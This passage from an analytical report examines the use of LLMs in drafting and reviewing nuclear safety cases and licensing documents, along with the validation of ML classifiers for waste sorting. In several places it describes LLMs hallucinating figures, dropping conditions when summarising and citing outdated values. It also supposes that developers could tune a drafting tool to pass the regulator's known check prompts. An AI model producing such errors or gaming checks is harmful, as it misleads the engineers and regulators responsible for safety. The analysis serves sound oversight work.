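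Guerra and Khlaaf also compare such scores with the 95% to 99% reliability that they say regulators expect of nuclear systems. But a score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, while reliability is the chance that equipment works when needed. If 2% of the figures in a draft are wrong, it does not follow that the plant has a 2% chance of failing.

In September 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, are not fully avoidable. Suhana Bedi and colleagues found that year that small changes to the wording of medical questions cut LLMs' accuracy by up to 38%. Also in 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found that many LLMs overgeneralise when they summarise research. An LLM that did this in a safety case might shorten "48 hours at 120 kW" to "48 hours".

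Bloomfield looked for this kind of loss in 285 claims from real safety and assurance cases. Google's Gemini Pro reduced each claim to a subject, a verb and an object for automated reasoning, then turned the result back into a sentence. The new sentence matched the original in 101 cases and kept its meaning in another 148. In the remaining 36, about 13%, the meaning had changed or partly disappeared; one claim, for example, lost the words "necessary to support safe operations".

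The rigid format caused some of those losses, so 13% is not an error rate for drafting. But Bloomfield points out that translating back can hide a mistake. If the model recorded that a threat assessment "is adequate" when the claim was only that somebody had performed one, the new sentence would repeat the error and the check would show the two versions as consistent.

There is little evidence from nuclear documents. In Idaho National Laboratory's 2026 comparison, the tool built on GPT-4o gave the wrong leak limit and two newer chatbots gave the right one. This suggests progress, but the comparison covered only one section. If a section contained 20 figures and all were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

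Graydon and Lehman found the same shortage of evidence for safety arguments in general. They surveyed 14 works on LLMs and assurance cases, eight of which tested the models' performance. Some tests covered only knowledge of notation, while others asked the model to reproduce examples that people had written, such as possible objections to 58 statements in a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider. The model fully identified more than half of those objections, but the examples in such tests were small and might have been in the LLMs' training data. Graydon and Lehman concluded in May 2025 that nobody had shown that LLMs could do this work for a full safety argument, which is a good reason not to rely on the tools but does not show that they fail.

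### From the page to the plant

Guerra and Khlaaf are right that a small error can have grave consequences, but they do not estimate how often this happens. The consequences depend largely on where the error is. A wrong date in the site's history will harm nobody, but a wrong figure in a part of the safety case that staff act on directly can go straight into an instruction. ONR's list of these parts includes operating rules, maintenance schedules, training requirements and emergency plans.

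Any error also has to get past the applicant's own reviewers and the regulator. If a draft contains N errors, the applicant finds a share a of them and the regulator finds a share r of the rest, the number left is

N × (1 − a) × (1 − r)

Suppose people write a draft with ten errors, the applicant finds 80% of them, and the regulator finds half of the rest, leaving one. An LLM might make five errors, but if its fluent text leads the applicant to find only 60% of them and the regulator again finds half of the rest, one error is still left. A comparison of the two methods therefore has to count the errors left in the finished documents, not those in the first drafts.

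A regulator's questions and audits can expose a lack of understanding as well as wrong figures, because the applicant's staff have to explain themselves. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, reports an Argonne National Laboratory analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications, which found that requests for information and audits dominated the exchanges between the NRC and applicants.

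Dave also contrasts the NuScale case, which took seven years and cost $500 million, with a goal of 18 months and $10 million. A shorter review need not be weaker if clearer applications make many of the reviewers' questions unnecessary, but more errors will get through if reviewers run out of time to ask.

An error that survives every review will rarely cause an accident by itself, because nuclear plants have several separate barriers against a release, but it is more likely to if it affects more than one of them. For example, if the same tool drafts the arguments for the store's spare fan and its emergency water supply, and takes the same wrong time from the same passage for both, the fan and the water will both arrive too late.

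### The laboratories' reply

Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, developers at Idaho National Laboratory, acknowledge in *From Data to Evidence* that LLMs may invent facts, cite values that are not in the sources and silently leave out required topics. They aim to make such errors visible before the applicant submits the document, but do not promise to eliminate them. They argue that this approach is easier to defend to a regulator than a promise to eliminate errors.

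In their framework, every passage is labeled with its source document, page and section. Before the LLM writes anything, the software checks whether the retrieved passages cover each topic that the NRC's guidance requires. The LLM receives only those passages, and it must cite one for every factual claim and visibly mark where information is missing. The software then flags any sentence that does not resemble a source passage, and a second LLM can check the flagged sentences.

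Engineers also list the systems that the reactor does not have, and the software writes a short "not applicable" statement under the headings for those systems. This deals with a fault in the earlier Idaho draft, which described emergency cooling that the design did not rely on.

Mandelli and colleagues applied the framework to a small research reactor at Idaho State University, for which it drafted 53 sections from about 140 documents. After drafting, the software compares physical values across all the sections, so it would flag a reactor power of 5 W in one chapter and 5.5 W in another.

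The developers' best answer to the critics is that software can compare every chapter of an application with every other. In applications written by people, different people write the chapters over months or years, and inconsistencies between chapters are a common reason for NRC questions. A US Department of Energy spokesperson told Nuclear News that inconsistencies of the kind Everstar's tool flagged might otherwise persist through several rounds of human review. The department wants experts to spend their time refining and reviewing drafts instead of writing them.

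LLMs can also look for weaknesses in an argument. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini for reasons the case for one project might fail. The lists overlapped, but each had items the other lacked. The exercise helped clarify the case. Neither list included the objection Bloomfield considered most important, although both included the general class it belonged to. He warns that the search is "somewhat addictive" and can displace actual thinking.

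These measures work better against missing or invented content than against a wrong figure in a plausible sentence. Mandelli and colleagues' software flags a sentence only if its similarity to every source passage is below 0.30, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A sentence that gave a leak limit as 10,500 would almost certainly pass even if the source said 5,500, because the rest of the wording would match. The framework also cannot ensure that anyone at the company understands the result.

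### A correct citation for an outdated value

Suppose an earlier design of the waste store had 40 canisters, which gave off 80 kW and would have heated the concrete to its limit in 72 hours. The current thermal report gives 48 hours for the new design, but also mentions the 72 hours in a section comparing the two designs. The LLM retrieves that section and writes that staff have 72 hours to restore cooling, citing the current report.

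The operator reads this and decides to keep the spare fan at another site. Fetching and fitting it will take 60 hours. The concrete would pass its limit 12 hours before the new fan started, although the operator expects to have 12 hours to spare.

The table shows which checks would find the error. Mandelli and colleagues' framework includes the similarity check, the priority for current documents and the comparison between sections.

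| Check | Would it find the error? |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the cited report contains the figure | No, because the report does contain it |
| Flag sentences that do not resemble a source | No, because the sentence closely matches its source |
| Prefer current documents to superseded ones | No, because the current report repeats the old value |
| Compare the same quantity in different sections | Only if another section gives 48 hours |
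| Read the whole of the cited section | Yes, if the reader notices which design the figure belongs to |
| Compare the heat load behind the figure with the current design | Yes, 80 kW does not match 120 kW |
| Recalculate the time | Yes |

The recalculation is simple if nearly all the heat stays in the vault. The heat needed to bring the concrete to its limit is 80 kW × 72 hours, or 5,760 kWh. At 120 kW the canisters produce that much in

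5,760 ÷ 120 = 48 hours

An engineer who understood the store would be suspicious even without the calculation, because the heat load has risen by half and the time cannot have stayed the same. Guerra and Khlaaf want licensing to produce this kind of understanding. Here it would let the engineer catch an error that the citation check and the similarity check both miss.

Developers could also make the error easier for software to find. If the source database stored the value as "72 hours at 80 kW" and the tool had to carry both numbers into the draft, a fixed rule could check the 80 kW against the current design. The rule would help with human drafts too, because people make the same mistake when they copy from an old report.

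### What happens to sensitive documents

Guerra and Khlaaf also raise a security objection that would apply even if every draft were perfect. Drafting tools need the applicant's own documents, and Microsoft wrote in its 2024 proposal that generative AI needs "real-time and project specific data" as well as past licensing documents. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that AI companies with no experience of classifying nuclear secrets will end up holding them. Attackers might extract information that helps a state or group build weapons, or insert false data that makes an unsafe plant look safe.

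The risk varies with the facility. Many US reactor licensing documents are already public, but details of an enrichment or reprocessing plant could help someone produce material for a weapon.

The risk of exposing confidential documents depends partly on whether the tool's model is trained on them or only retrieves passages from them. Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, has trained a language model on its own proprietary nuclear data. Users may be able to extract fragments of such data from the trained model. Retrieval keeps the documents out of the model's training, so the operator can restrict who sees them and delete them afterwards. However, the retrieved passages are sent to the computers that run the model, so confidentiality also depends on who controls those computers.

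One way to protect sensitive material is to use a government cloud, a separate set of data centres that meets official security rules. The Idaho team did this, which limited it to an older LLM. Everstar's demonstration used openly available documents, so it did not test whether the tool can protect sensitive material. According to Nuclear News, the planned pilot with approved safety documents would have to move to a secure environment.

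A company could instead run a model on its own computers, so that no document leaves the site. That limits the company to models it can obtain and has the equipment to run.

Neither arrangement protects against false information in the document library, or against an employee who uses the search tool to collect in an hour information that would once have taken weeks to gather. To limit the second danger, the tool should retrieve only documents that the user already has permission to read.

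### A ban or a duty to declare

To justify a ban on safety grounds, the critics would need to show that finished documents are worse when people write them with LLMs than without. Guerra and Khlaaf do not compare the two. To support their claim that checking would cancel out the time saved, they cite a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, which found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The study gives reason to distrust estimates of time saved, but it concerns programming with tools from early 2025.

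The developers have not made the comparison either, and in nuclear safety the burden of proof normally falls on whoever wants to introduce something new. Graydon and Lehman draw a more limited conclusion than the institute and call such tools "experimental". They add that engineers could get help with writing without using an LLM. If LLMs absorb common patterns of argument and objection, companies could give engineers the same patterns as checklists.

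A complete ban would also rule out uses in which an LLM writes none of the argument, such as looking for missing topics or suggesting objections. These uses can help find mistakes people made, and engineers still have to judge each result. The critics' case is strongest against generating fault analysis and justifications for safety measures, because writing these is closest to doing the reasoning itself and a plausible error there does the most harm.

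Under Britain's June 2026 guide, a safety case should disclose where and how AI was used, including for drafting text, compiling arguments and safety analysis. The licensee has to apply appropriate oversight to the AI's output. ONR describes these as initial expectations, and they do not specify how much checking is enough. But an inspector who knows that an LLM drafted the section on cooling can ask the engineer responsible for it why the answer is 48 hours, and what would happen if the canisters were hotter.

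## Language models inside the regulator

The NRC now has its own LLMs for reading applications, and it has fewer people and less time for each review than before. If its reviewers and the applicants rely on similar models, both may overlook the same mistakes.

### Tools in use and tools on trial

The agency's main tool is SimplifAI, an optional internal chatbot launched in August 2025. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web. Its developers built background information into it, such as the agency's mission and principles of good regulation, so staff don't have to add this to each prompt.

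The NRC's *How We Are Using SI*, the renamed inventory, had four entries in November 2026.

| Tool | Listed purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SimplifAI | Finding and generating text for licensing, oversight and other regulatory work | Deployed |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Routine administration and communication | Deployed |
| USAi, a shared government service | Secure access to several advanced models | Pre-deployment |
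| ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government | Learning what general models can do with non-sensitive information | Pre-deployment |

The list is short because the NRC combines many uses in each entry. It had four entries in March too, when Basia Sall, who is also the agency's chief data officer, told FedScoop that the NRC had "a lot of different use cases" and that most were still pilots. The Department of Health and Human Services, by comparison, listed nearly 450 uses. Because the NRC's entries are so broad, outsiders can't tell which licensing tasks involve an LLM, or whether staff used one in a particular review. According to the inventory, the tools do not replace professional judgement or legal interpretation. That is the agency's policy, and finding out how closely staff follow it would require a study of actual reviews.

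In March the NRC was testing OpenAI and Google models on public data only. The restriction kept confidential designs out of the trials, but it may also have made the models look better than they are, since their developers could have trained them on the same public documents.

*FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders, September 2025) listed much wider ambitions, including using AI in licence renewals, environmental reviews, rulemaking, inspection preparation and repeat reviews of advanced reactor designs. The plan described the agency's AI policies as still in development and promised measures of success but set none. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) added a tool for acceptance reviews and a pilot of AI agents, both planned for 2026.

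In September 2026, a new strategy was months away, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. On 4 November, the NRC still listed the September 2025 plan, and no later one, among its accomplishments, so the new strategy had apparently not appeared. Caroline Carusone, the chief AI officer since June, wants to judge success by results such as a technical reviewer finding relevant information faster, without any loss of quality or independence. The time saved is fairly easy to measure, but finding out whether faster reviewers miss more would take a separate test, using documents containing errors the testers already know about.

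### Reviewing a power uprate

The clearest public account of SimplifAI in licensing concerns power uprates, in which an operator asks to run an existing reactor at higher power. According to Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, a review covers about 120 technical areas, divided among 17 branches of the agency. The goal is to finish each review in less than 12 months.

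NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. Technical reviewers then draft a safety evaluation, the document that records the agency's findings, and leave gaps where the application lacks information they need. They send the operator requests for additional information and use the replies to fill the gaps.

For this work the NRC set up two "companions", each a version of SimplifAI for a particular job. A companion has a system message with rules and goals, a curated collection of documents, and a set of prompts.

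Project managers use their companion to summarise the plant, prepare for the first meeting and check that the application covers the required elements. They can also ask it to sort an application's technical sections into three bins, using criteria from an NRC procedure, and to explain each choice. The sorting looks less routine than the rest, although Nakanishi calls the project managers' tasks routine and administrative. It is part of a graded approach that gives some topics more scrutiny than others. If the model puts a difficult section in the wrong bin, reviewers may not look at it closely enough to notice the mistake.

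One of the four tasks of the technical reviewers' companion is to compare an application with precedents. Suppose an operator asks to raise its reactor's power by 15% and cites a similar plant that was allowed the same increase. The model might quickly show that the other plant had replaced its steam generators first. If it left this out, the precedent would seem stronger than it is.

A language model can also check a new application against past requests for information. If reviewers asked the last five applicants how a certain pump would cope with hotter water, the model can look for the answer in the new application, and the reviewer can raise any gap in the first week instead of the sixth month. This check can't find a problem that no earlier reviewer asked about.

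The companion also extracts the licensing basis, which is the set of requirements and commitments that apply to one plant. For an old reactor, these may be scattered through decades of letters. The main danger is that the model extracts a commitment that a later letter replaced.

Templates for the technical evaluation bring the model closest to the decision. A template might contain a standard paragraph on containment pressure, with spaces for the calculated peak and the limit. Copying the two numbers is clerical work, but a sentence that calls the margin between them acceptable is a safety finding that a reviewer must be able to defend.

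In September 2025, reviewers were trying out prompts on current applications. Nakanishi's slides give no error rates or time savings. Nakanishi stresses careful selection of the source documents, which the NRC promises not to shortcut. The selection also limits what the tool can find. If the library left out the one uprate that ran into trouble, every precedent the tool found would look reassuring.

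### Less time and fewer people

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, limits reviews of new reactors to 18 months (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*). The limit is achievable in at least some cases. The NRC finished its safety evaluation for TerraPower's Wyoming plant in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11% under budget, although this was for permission to build the plant, not yet to run it.

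It is hard to say how much AI contributes to such results, because the agency has been making other changes at the same time. For instance, it reused environmental information from the developer Kairos's first test reactor when reviewing the second.

The NRC is losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. Many of those who left were senior experts, and Crowell expected interns and fellows to replace them. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut another 196 full-time posts, or 7%.

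The NRC presents SimplifAI partly as a way to capture institutional knowledge before it is lost. A document library can preserve a reviewer's question about a valve and the operator's answer, but it is less likely to capture what the reviewer never wrote down, such as which supplier's calculations usually needed rechecking.

The agency also relies on experts to catch the tool's mistakes. Nicholas Buggs, its chief enterprise architect, told a symposium in March 2026 that subject matter experts are always there to validate the output, FedScoop reported. But the senior staff, who are best able to do this, have been leaving. A new reviewer can confirm that a cited passage exists but may not know that a different passage matters more.

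Inspection hours could also fall. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) describes an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours at operating plants by 40%, though officials said the inspectors stationed at each plant would not be affected. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found things the plants had not, some of them significant for safety. An inspector who watches a valve fail to close has evidence that comparing documents could not provide, so cutting inspections would matter more if document reviews came to depend on LLMs.

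### What the NRC promises about independence

Critics question the agency's independence whether or not it uses LLMs. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that governments have reduced the independence of nuclear regulators in the name of an AI arms race. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, cited the Fukushima accident in Japan, which followed years of collusion between the government and the plant's operator.

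At the May hearing, senators focused on the plan to let applicants reuse data from Energy and Defense Department projects. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, promised a rigorous review and no "rubber-stamping". He said that if an Energy Department pilot project had tested a fuel, the NRC would not repeat the tests but would examine the data to see how they met its requirements. He did not answer directly when senators asked how the NRC would judge whether the data were valid.

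In October's final rule, the NRC repeated its promise of independent review and said it was not delegating its functions to any other agency. It also added a subsection on safety standards in response to comments. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the traditional route slow and expensive. FedScoop reported that some opponents worried classified data could escape civilian oversight.

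An independent review requires reviewers who are free to reject the application and who use methods that are unlikely to repeat the applicant's mistakes. The rule's wording protects the NRC's freedom to decide but does much less to prevent the same error from affecting both sides' work. For example, a thermometer in a federal fuel test might read 20°C too low. If the applicant used the data to show that the fuel stays below its temperature limit, the NRC might check this with its own computer model but use the same measurements. Both results would then be about 20°C too low, and their agreement would wrongly appear to confirm the applicant's result.

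Reuse can still be reasonable, because repeating every fuel test would take years and many of the repeats would find nothing new. But the NRC would need to examine how the measurements were made, which is close to what the senators asked about.

### When two checks miss the same errors

In what nuclear engineers call a common-cause failure, one cause disables several pieces of equipment at once, as when a flood stops two backup pumps in the same room. A single cause can also make several checks on a document fail together.

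Suppose a set of draft applications contains 1,000 errors. The applicants' check misses 10% of them, so 100 reach the NRC. The NRC's check also misses 10% of errors. If the two checks miss errors independently, the NRC overlooks 10 of the 100, or 1% of the original errors.

Now suppose that half of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a type of table that both models misread. Fifty errors are then invisible to both. The other misses are unrelated and coincide only two or three times, so about 53 errors get through, or roughly 5%. In general,

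share missed by both ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is the share of errors that each check misses, and β is the share of those misses with a common cause. With p at 10%, the results are as follows.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Errors that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 25% | 31 |
| 50% | 53 |
| All | 100 |

More accurate models would help less than one might expect. If each check missed only 5% of errors but the two still shared half of their misses, about 26 errors would get through, more than twice as many as with two unrelated checks that each miss 10%.

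The NRC might not notice the problem in its own tests. Its check would find 90% of the errors in a random sample of all errors, but only about 47 of the 100 that the applicants' check had already missed. To measure the lower rate, the agency would need applicants to share errors that their LLMs had missed, so that it could test its own tools on them.

The value of β for licensing documents appears to be unknown, but there are reasons to think it isn't zero. SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model, and so did the Microsoft drafting tool that Idaho National Laboratory tested. Applicants' tools and the NRC's tools also search many of the same documents. The NRC opened an AI-powered search of its document system to the public in January 2025, and it has been publishing curated data sets for outside use.

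Shared documents are mostly good, because applicants should know the precedents. But if an applicant uses a model to answer every question in the NRC's archive of past requests, and the NRC then uses its own model to check the application against that archive, the application will pass easily. Both models could miss a new kind of weakness in the design, because neither was set up to check for it.

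Choosing a model from a different company would remove some common causes of error. The NRC could do this through USAi if it knew which model the applicant had used. The kind of disclosure that Britain's ONR now expects in safety cases would help if it included the model's name.

A different model wouldn't always be enough, though. In the earlier example of the waste store, the outdated figure of 72 hours was in the cited report, so any LLM asked to check the citation should confirm it. Recalculating the time from the heat load would expose the mistake because it relies on different evidence.

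The NRC has tools for that sort of check. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory spent four years building the reference models the agency uses to evaluate TerraPower's reactor, according to Cowboy State Daily. His team also uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents. This gives the NRC a reason to ask its contractors, as well as applicants, where they have used AI, though it does not suggest an error in the reference models.

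The NRC collaborated on the Energy Department's test of AI drafting. Its advice could make drafts clearer and easier to review. But if developers tuned a drafting tool until its output satisfied the NRC's standard prompts, passing those prompts would be weaker evidence about the application. Reviewers could guard against this by keeping some checks unpublished and changing them from time to time.

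Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, points out that the NRC's extensive guidance on how people work with automation covers the systems of applicants and licensees. He wants the agency to apply the same discipline to its own reviews.

### Agents on both sides

Dave and colleagues propose going much further than a search assistant, with the applicant and the NRC each running AI agents that exchange questions and answers directly. Each side would keep its documents private. An agent could release information only as a signed message, which would go into a shared record that nobody could alter. People would step in at decisions that matter for safety.

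The proposal assumes that most of the delay arises between the two organisations rather than within either one. NuScale's review involved about 4,000 requests for information. Dave and colleagues compare their system with a reconstructed baseline of 42 months and $89 million. They estimate that a review would take 21 months and cost $54 million to $74 million if each side used agents separately, or take 15 months and cost $21 million to $44 million with direct exchange.

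On those figures, only direct exchange would meet the 18-month limit. The figures are projections, calibrated on documents from past reviews and supported by a working pilot, so they don't show what would happen in a real review. The TerraPower evaluation also met the limit with an ordinary review, which suggests that the 42-month baseline may be too pessimistic, at least for a construction permit.

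Keeping each side's documents private protects trade secrets and the regulator's internal discussions, but it doesn't make the agents' errors independent. Two agents built on the same LLM could misread the same sentence and agree on the wrong meaning. Automatic answers would also make the NRC's questions a weaker test of whether the applicant understands its plant, because an agent can retrieve an answer without anyone at the company thinking about the question.

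Much would therefore depend on which questions reach a person. Software that sorts questions by topic might classify a question about the time limit for restoring cooling in the waste store as routine.

A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant legal, material or safety effects. Agencies must provide human oversight of such AI, assess its impact and monitor it continuously. The definition probably covers an agent that settles technical questions but not a tool that finds old letters. Whether it covers a tool that fills in evaluation templates depends on how much independent thought the reviewer adds before signing.

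### Event reports and work with other regulators

Much of the international cooperation concerns AI that operators use. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists regulators from Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Spain and the United States among the project's supporters.

A smaller group is working on regulators' own use of language models. The NRC, France's regulator ASNR and the German safety organisation GRS are developing a framework for using language processing in oversight, with a case study from each. As of September 2026, their joint paper was still in preparation. The NRC's case study covers event reports, in which operators describe certain faults and incidents at their plants. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a related talk from September 2025 on using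 ML to identify reports of events in which human performance played a part.

Errors in classifying reports are easier to tolerate than errors in a licensing review. For example, if a classifier finds 90% of the reports that involve human error, it will find 90 of 100 one year and 135 of 150 the next, so the 50% increase is still visible. No plant gets a licence because of one misclassified report, and staff can check the classifier by reading a sample of the reports and counting its mistakes.

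The trend is reliable only while the classifier keeps finding the same share of the relevant reports. Suppose operators start writing their reports with LLMs, and the new wording mentions people's actions less directly. If the classifier then finds only 60% of the 150 reports, it will again count 90, and the NRC will see no increase. Reading a random sample each year would show that the classifier was missing more reports, as long as the agency still has people who know what to look for.

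## What evidence would justify relying on a model

The NRC can check a yearly sample of event reports to see whether a classifier has got worse, but an operator needs evidence before it starts relying on one. Suppose a site is sorting scrap from a closed reactor on a conveyor. Nearly all of it is low-level waste, but about one piece in 200 is a steel spring that spent years close to the reactor core and is intermediate-level waste. A camera photographs each piece, and a model labels it "spring" or "other". A spring labelled "other" could end up in a low-level container.

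### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification means checking that the model meets its written specification. If the specification requires the model to find 99% of the springs in photographs from the site's camera, the developers can test this on photographs they held back from training.

Validation means showing that the model does its intended job in the conditions where the site will use it. Here, the job is to keep springs out of low-level containers. A model could meet its specification and still fail at this if, for example, the specification covers only whole springs but the scrap also contains broken ones that are just as radioactive. ML developers use the word differently, and call the examples for checking a model during training "validation data".

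Assurance is all the evidence and argument for relying on the system. It includes the test results, the origin of the training data, what happens to a spring that the model misses, who may change the software, and how staff would notice if the system's performance got worse.

Validation has to start before anyone builds the model. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, groups validation with defining the system's purpose and treats verification as a later step. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on a trial in which regulators and nuclear companies examined proposed uses of ML, divides the case for a system into three claims: that its requirements are well enough defined, that it meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. For the sorter, the operator would have to show that "spring" covers every item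 that matters, that the model finds enough of those items now, and that it will still do so when the site opens another vault.

These claims are harder to support for ML than for ordinary software. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study that ONR commissioned, explains that the usual methods assume a complete specification, which defines the correct output for every input. Nobody can write one for recognising a spring in a photograph, and a site that had one would probably not need ML. The training data take the place of the specification, so the correct output is undefined for anything the training photographs leave out.

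Mistakes in a model are also harder to correct than faults in ordinary software. A programmer who fixes a fault in ordinary software can test mainly the part that changed. Retraining a model to recognise broken springs may also change how it labels everything else, so developers have to repeat all the tests.

In Britain, the case for a computer-based safety system has two parts. The first, production excellence, is evidence that the developers followed good practice at every stage. The second, independent confidence-building measures, consists of checks of the finished system by other people. Adelard finds that ML weakens both. Developers have little settled good practice to follow, and following it would prevent fewer faults because nobody can trace a model's behaviour back to a design decision. The independent checkers can analyse some of the surrounding code but can often do little with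 the trained model except test it from outside.

### How many tests are enough

If a model misses a share p of springs, the chance that it finds all of n springs in a test is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below p, testers need enough springs to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Miss rate to rule out | Springs needed if the model finds them all | Springs needed if it misses one |
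|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

The top row matches the target for one proposal in ONR's trial, which was to find defects in radiographs (X-ray or gamma-ray pictures) of welds. The companies aimed for a 90% probability of detecting an unacceptable defect, with 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. A model tested on 29 such defects would meet this standard if it found them all. The bottom row is a thousand times more demanding and needs about a thousand times as many tests.

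The same arithmetic applies to people. According to ONR, the manual process for picking out certain waste items has sent no waste to the wrong place, but its report does not give the number of items handled. If staff had handled 300 intermediate-level items without a mistake, their true error rate could still be 1%.

The formula holds only if the tests are independent and representative. Suppose the testers take 100 photographs of each of 300 springs. The 30,000 photographs may amount to only 300 independent tests, because a model that misses a sludge-coated spring in one photograph is likely to miss it in the others. In that case, if the model missed no springs, the testers could claim only a miss rate below 1 in 100, not below 1 in 10,000.

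The test springs have to vary in the same way as those on the conveyor, so the testers would ideally take them from the conveyor at random. If one piece in 200 is a spring, finding 30,000 of them means examining six million pieces. At 2,000 pieces a day and 250 working days a year, this would take 12 years, and the site would probably have finished sorting by then. Someone would also have to identify each piece without relying on the model.

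A successful test shows only average performance, so the model could miss every spring of one design and still meet the 1-in-10,000 target if that design was rare enough. Accurate readings from an ordinary weighing scale at 10 kg and 20 kg are evidence that it will be accurate at 15 kg. But ML models can behave erratically between two similar inputs, so Adelard considers it very unlikely that testing alone could give the necessary confidence.

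Developers can also make a test set less reliable by reusing it too often. Suppose they produce 20 versions of the model, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and test them all on the same 300 springs. Each version has about a 5% chance of finding every spring by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so, and the developers would naturally choose that one. They need to keep a final set of springs that they use only once.

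Other nuclear uses have even less data. A plant has no real plutonium thefts on which to test a loss detector. A plant that closes its balance monthly would also need 59 months without a false alarm to show that fewer than 5% of balances cause one. An LLM's drafts are also difficult to test, because a drafting task has no single correct answer and experts have to judge each draft. ONR points out that validation can be easier for a model trained on labelled data to do one task, because a person can check, for instance, whether a marked weld has a defect.

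### When a test result stops applying

A miss rate depends on the waste as well as the model. Suppose a model misses 0.1% of whole springs and 10% of broken ones. If 5% of the springs in the first vault are broken, the overall miss rate is about 0.6%. If 40% are broken in the next vault, it rises to about 4%. The miss rate measured in the first vault therefore does not apply to the second, even though the software is the same.

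Changes to the model have less predictable effects. Adelard states that developers have to repeat all testing after any change to the data or the model, even one made to correct a single weakness. ONR says that not every change needs complete revalidation. The two positions are compatible if the changes that don't need it are mainly to equipment or software outside the model. A new label printer would not affect the model's inputs, but a new camera might, and retraining certainly could change its outputs. ONR wants operators to define in advance how they will assess the effect of each kind of change.

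This is one reason to freeze a model once it is in use. The models in ONR's trial would not learn from new data during operation. ONR also warns that suppliers may resist handing over evidence about their components or training data because of intellectual property. The operator remains legally responsible, so its contract with the supplier needs to guarantee access to this evidence and notice of any changes.

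Moving the sorter to another site also means validating it again. Experience from the first site could make this faster, for instance by showing which kinds of scrap cause mistakes, but it cannot replace tests on the new site's waste.

### Training on simulated data

Developers often have too few real examples to train a model, let alone test it. For example, high manufacturing standards leave few defective welds, so ONR recommends considering from the start whether synthetic data or data from other applications would be suitable. For the sorter, developers could photograph a hundred springs and paste their images into thousands of pictures of scrap.

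A simulator contains only what its developers thought to include. The pasted springs might be clean and fully visible, while real ones are rusty, tangled in wire or half buried. Simulated gamma spectra might leave out detector drift as the room warms up, or radiation from a drum in the next bay. In Sandia's reprocessing studies, the results depended heavily on whether the simulated sensors shared a calibration error.

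Simulation can also add features that don't exist in reality, known as artefacts. Pasting may leave a faint edge around each spring. If nothing else in the pictures has such an edge, the model can do very well in training by detecting the edges. Simulated test pictures have the same edges, so the model might find 99% of the springs in them but only half of those on the conveyor. Real data can cause a similar problem. Adelard gives the example of a medical model that learns to recognise the name of a hospital on an image, because most of the positive examples came from that hospital.

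Developers can check for this problem by pasting harmless washers into the pictures in the same way. If the model labels the washers as springs, it is probably detecting the pasting. They can also recreate a real photograph in the simulator and run the model on both versions. If it finds the spring only in the simulated one, some difference between the two pictures caused the miss, and they can change one feature at a time to find out which.

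The final test has to use real springs that played no part in training, because a perfect score on even 30,000 simulated springs would only show that the model works on simulated springs. The test set can be much smaller than the training set. If a model trained on 100,000 simulated pictures found all 299 real springs in a test, that would support a claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.

A physical stand-in is closer to reality but can still leave things out. In another proposal from ONR's trial, a model would analyse video of sludge as it drops, estimate how runny it is, and advise staff how much to put in a waste skip. The developers will probably train it on a test rig, using materials with known properties that may lack the gas bubbles or scraps of metal found in real sludge. The provisional target is to get at least two of every three drops right. This allows for an occasional error,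 but the model may get all three wrong if they all contain something absent from the test materials.

### What the three regulators advise

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States also concluded that testing alone was not enough. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability" of an AI component. This need not contradict the arithmetic above. A test on 30,000 springs puts an upper limit on the miss rate for springs like those tested, but an engineer could not apply that figure to another site or to next year's waste the way they might apply the failure rate of a standard valve.

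The paper sorts uses by how much a failure would matter and how independently the system acts. This gives four regions.

| | People can check the output before acting on it | The system acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region 1: possibly more flexibility in deployment | Region 2: less time to correct faults, so the model needs careful upkeep |
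| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region 3: the output needs robust verification | Region 4: the AI has to work properly, or sturdier systems have to limit the harm |

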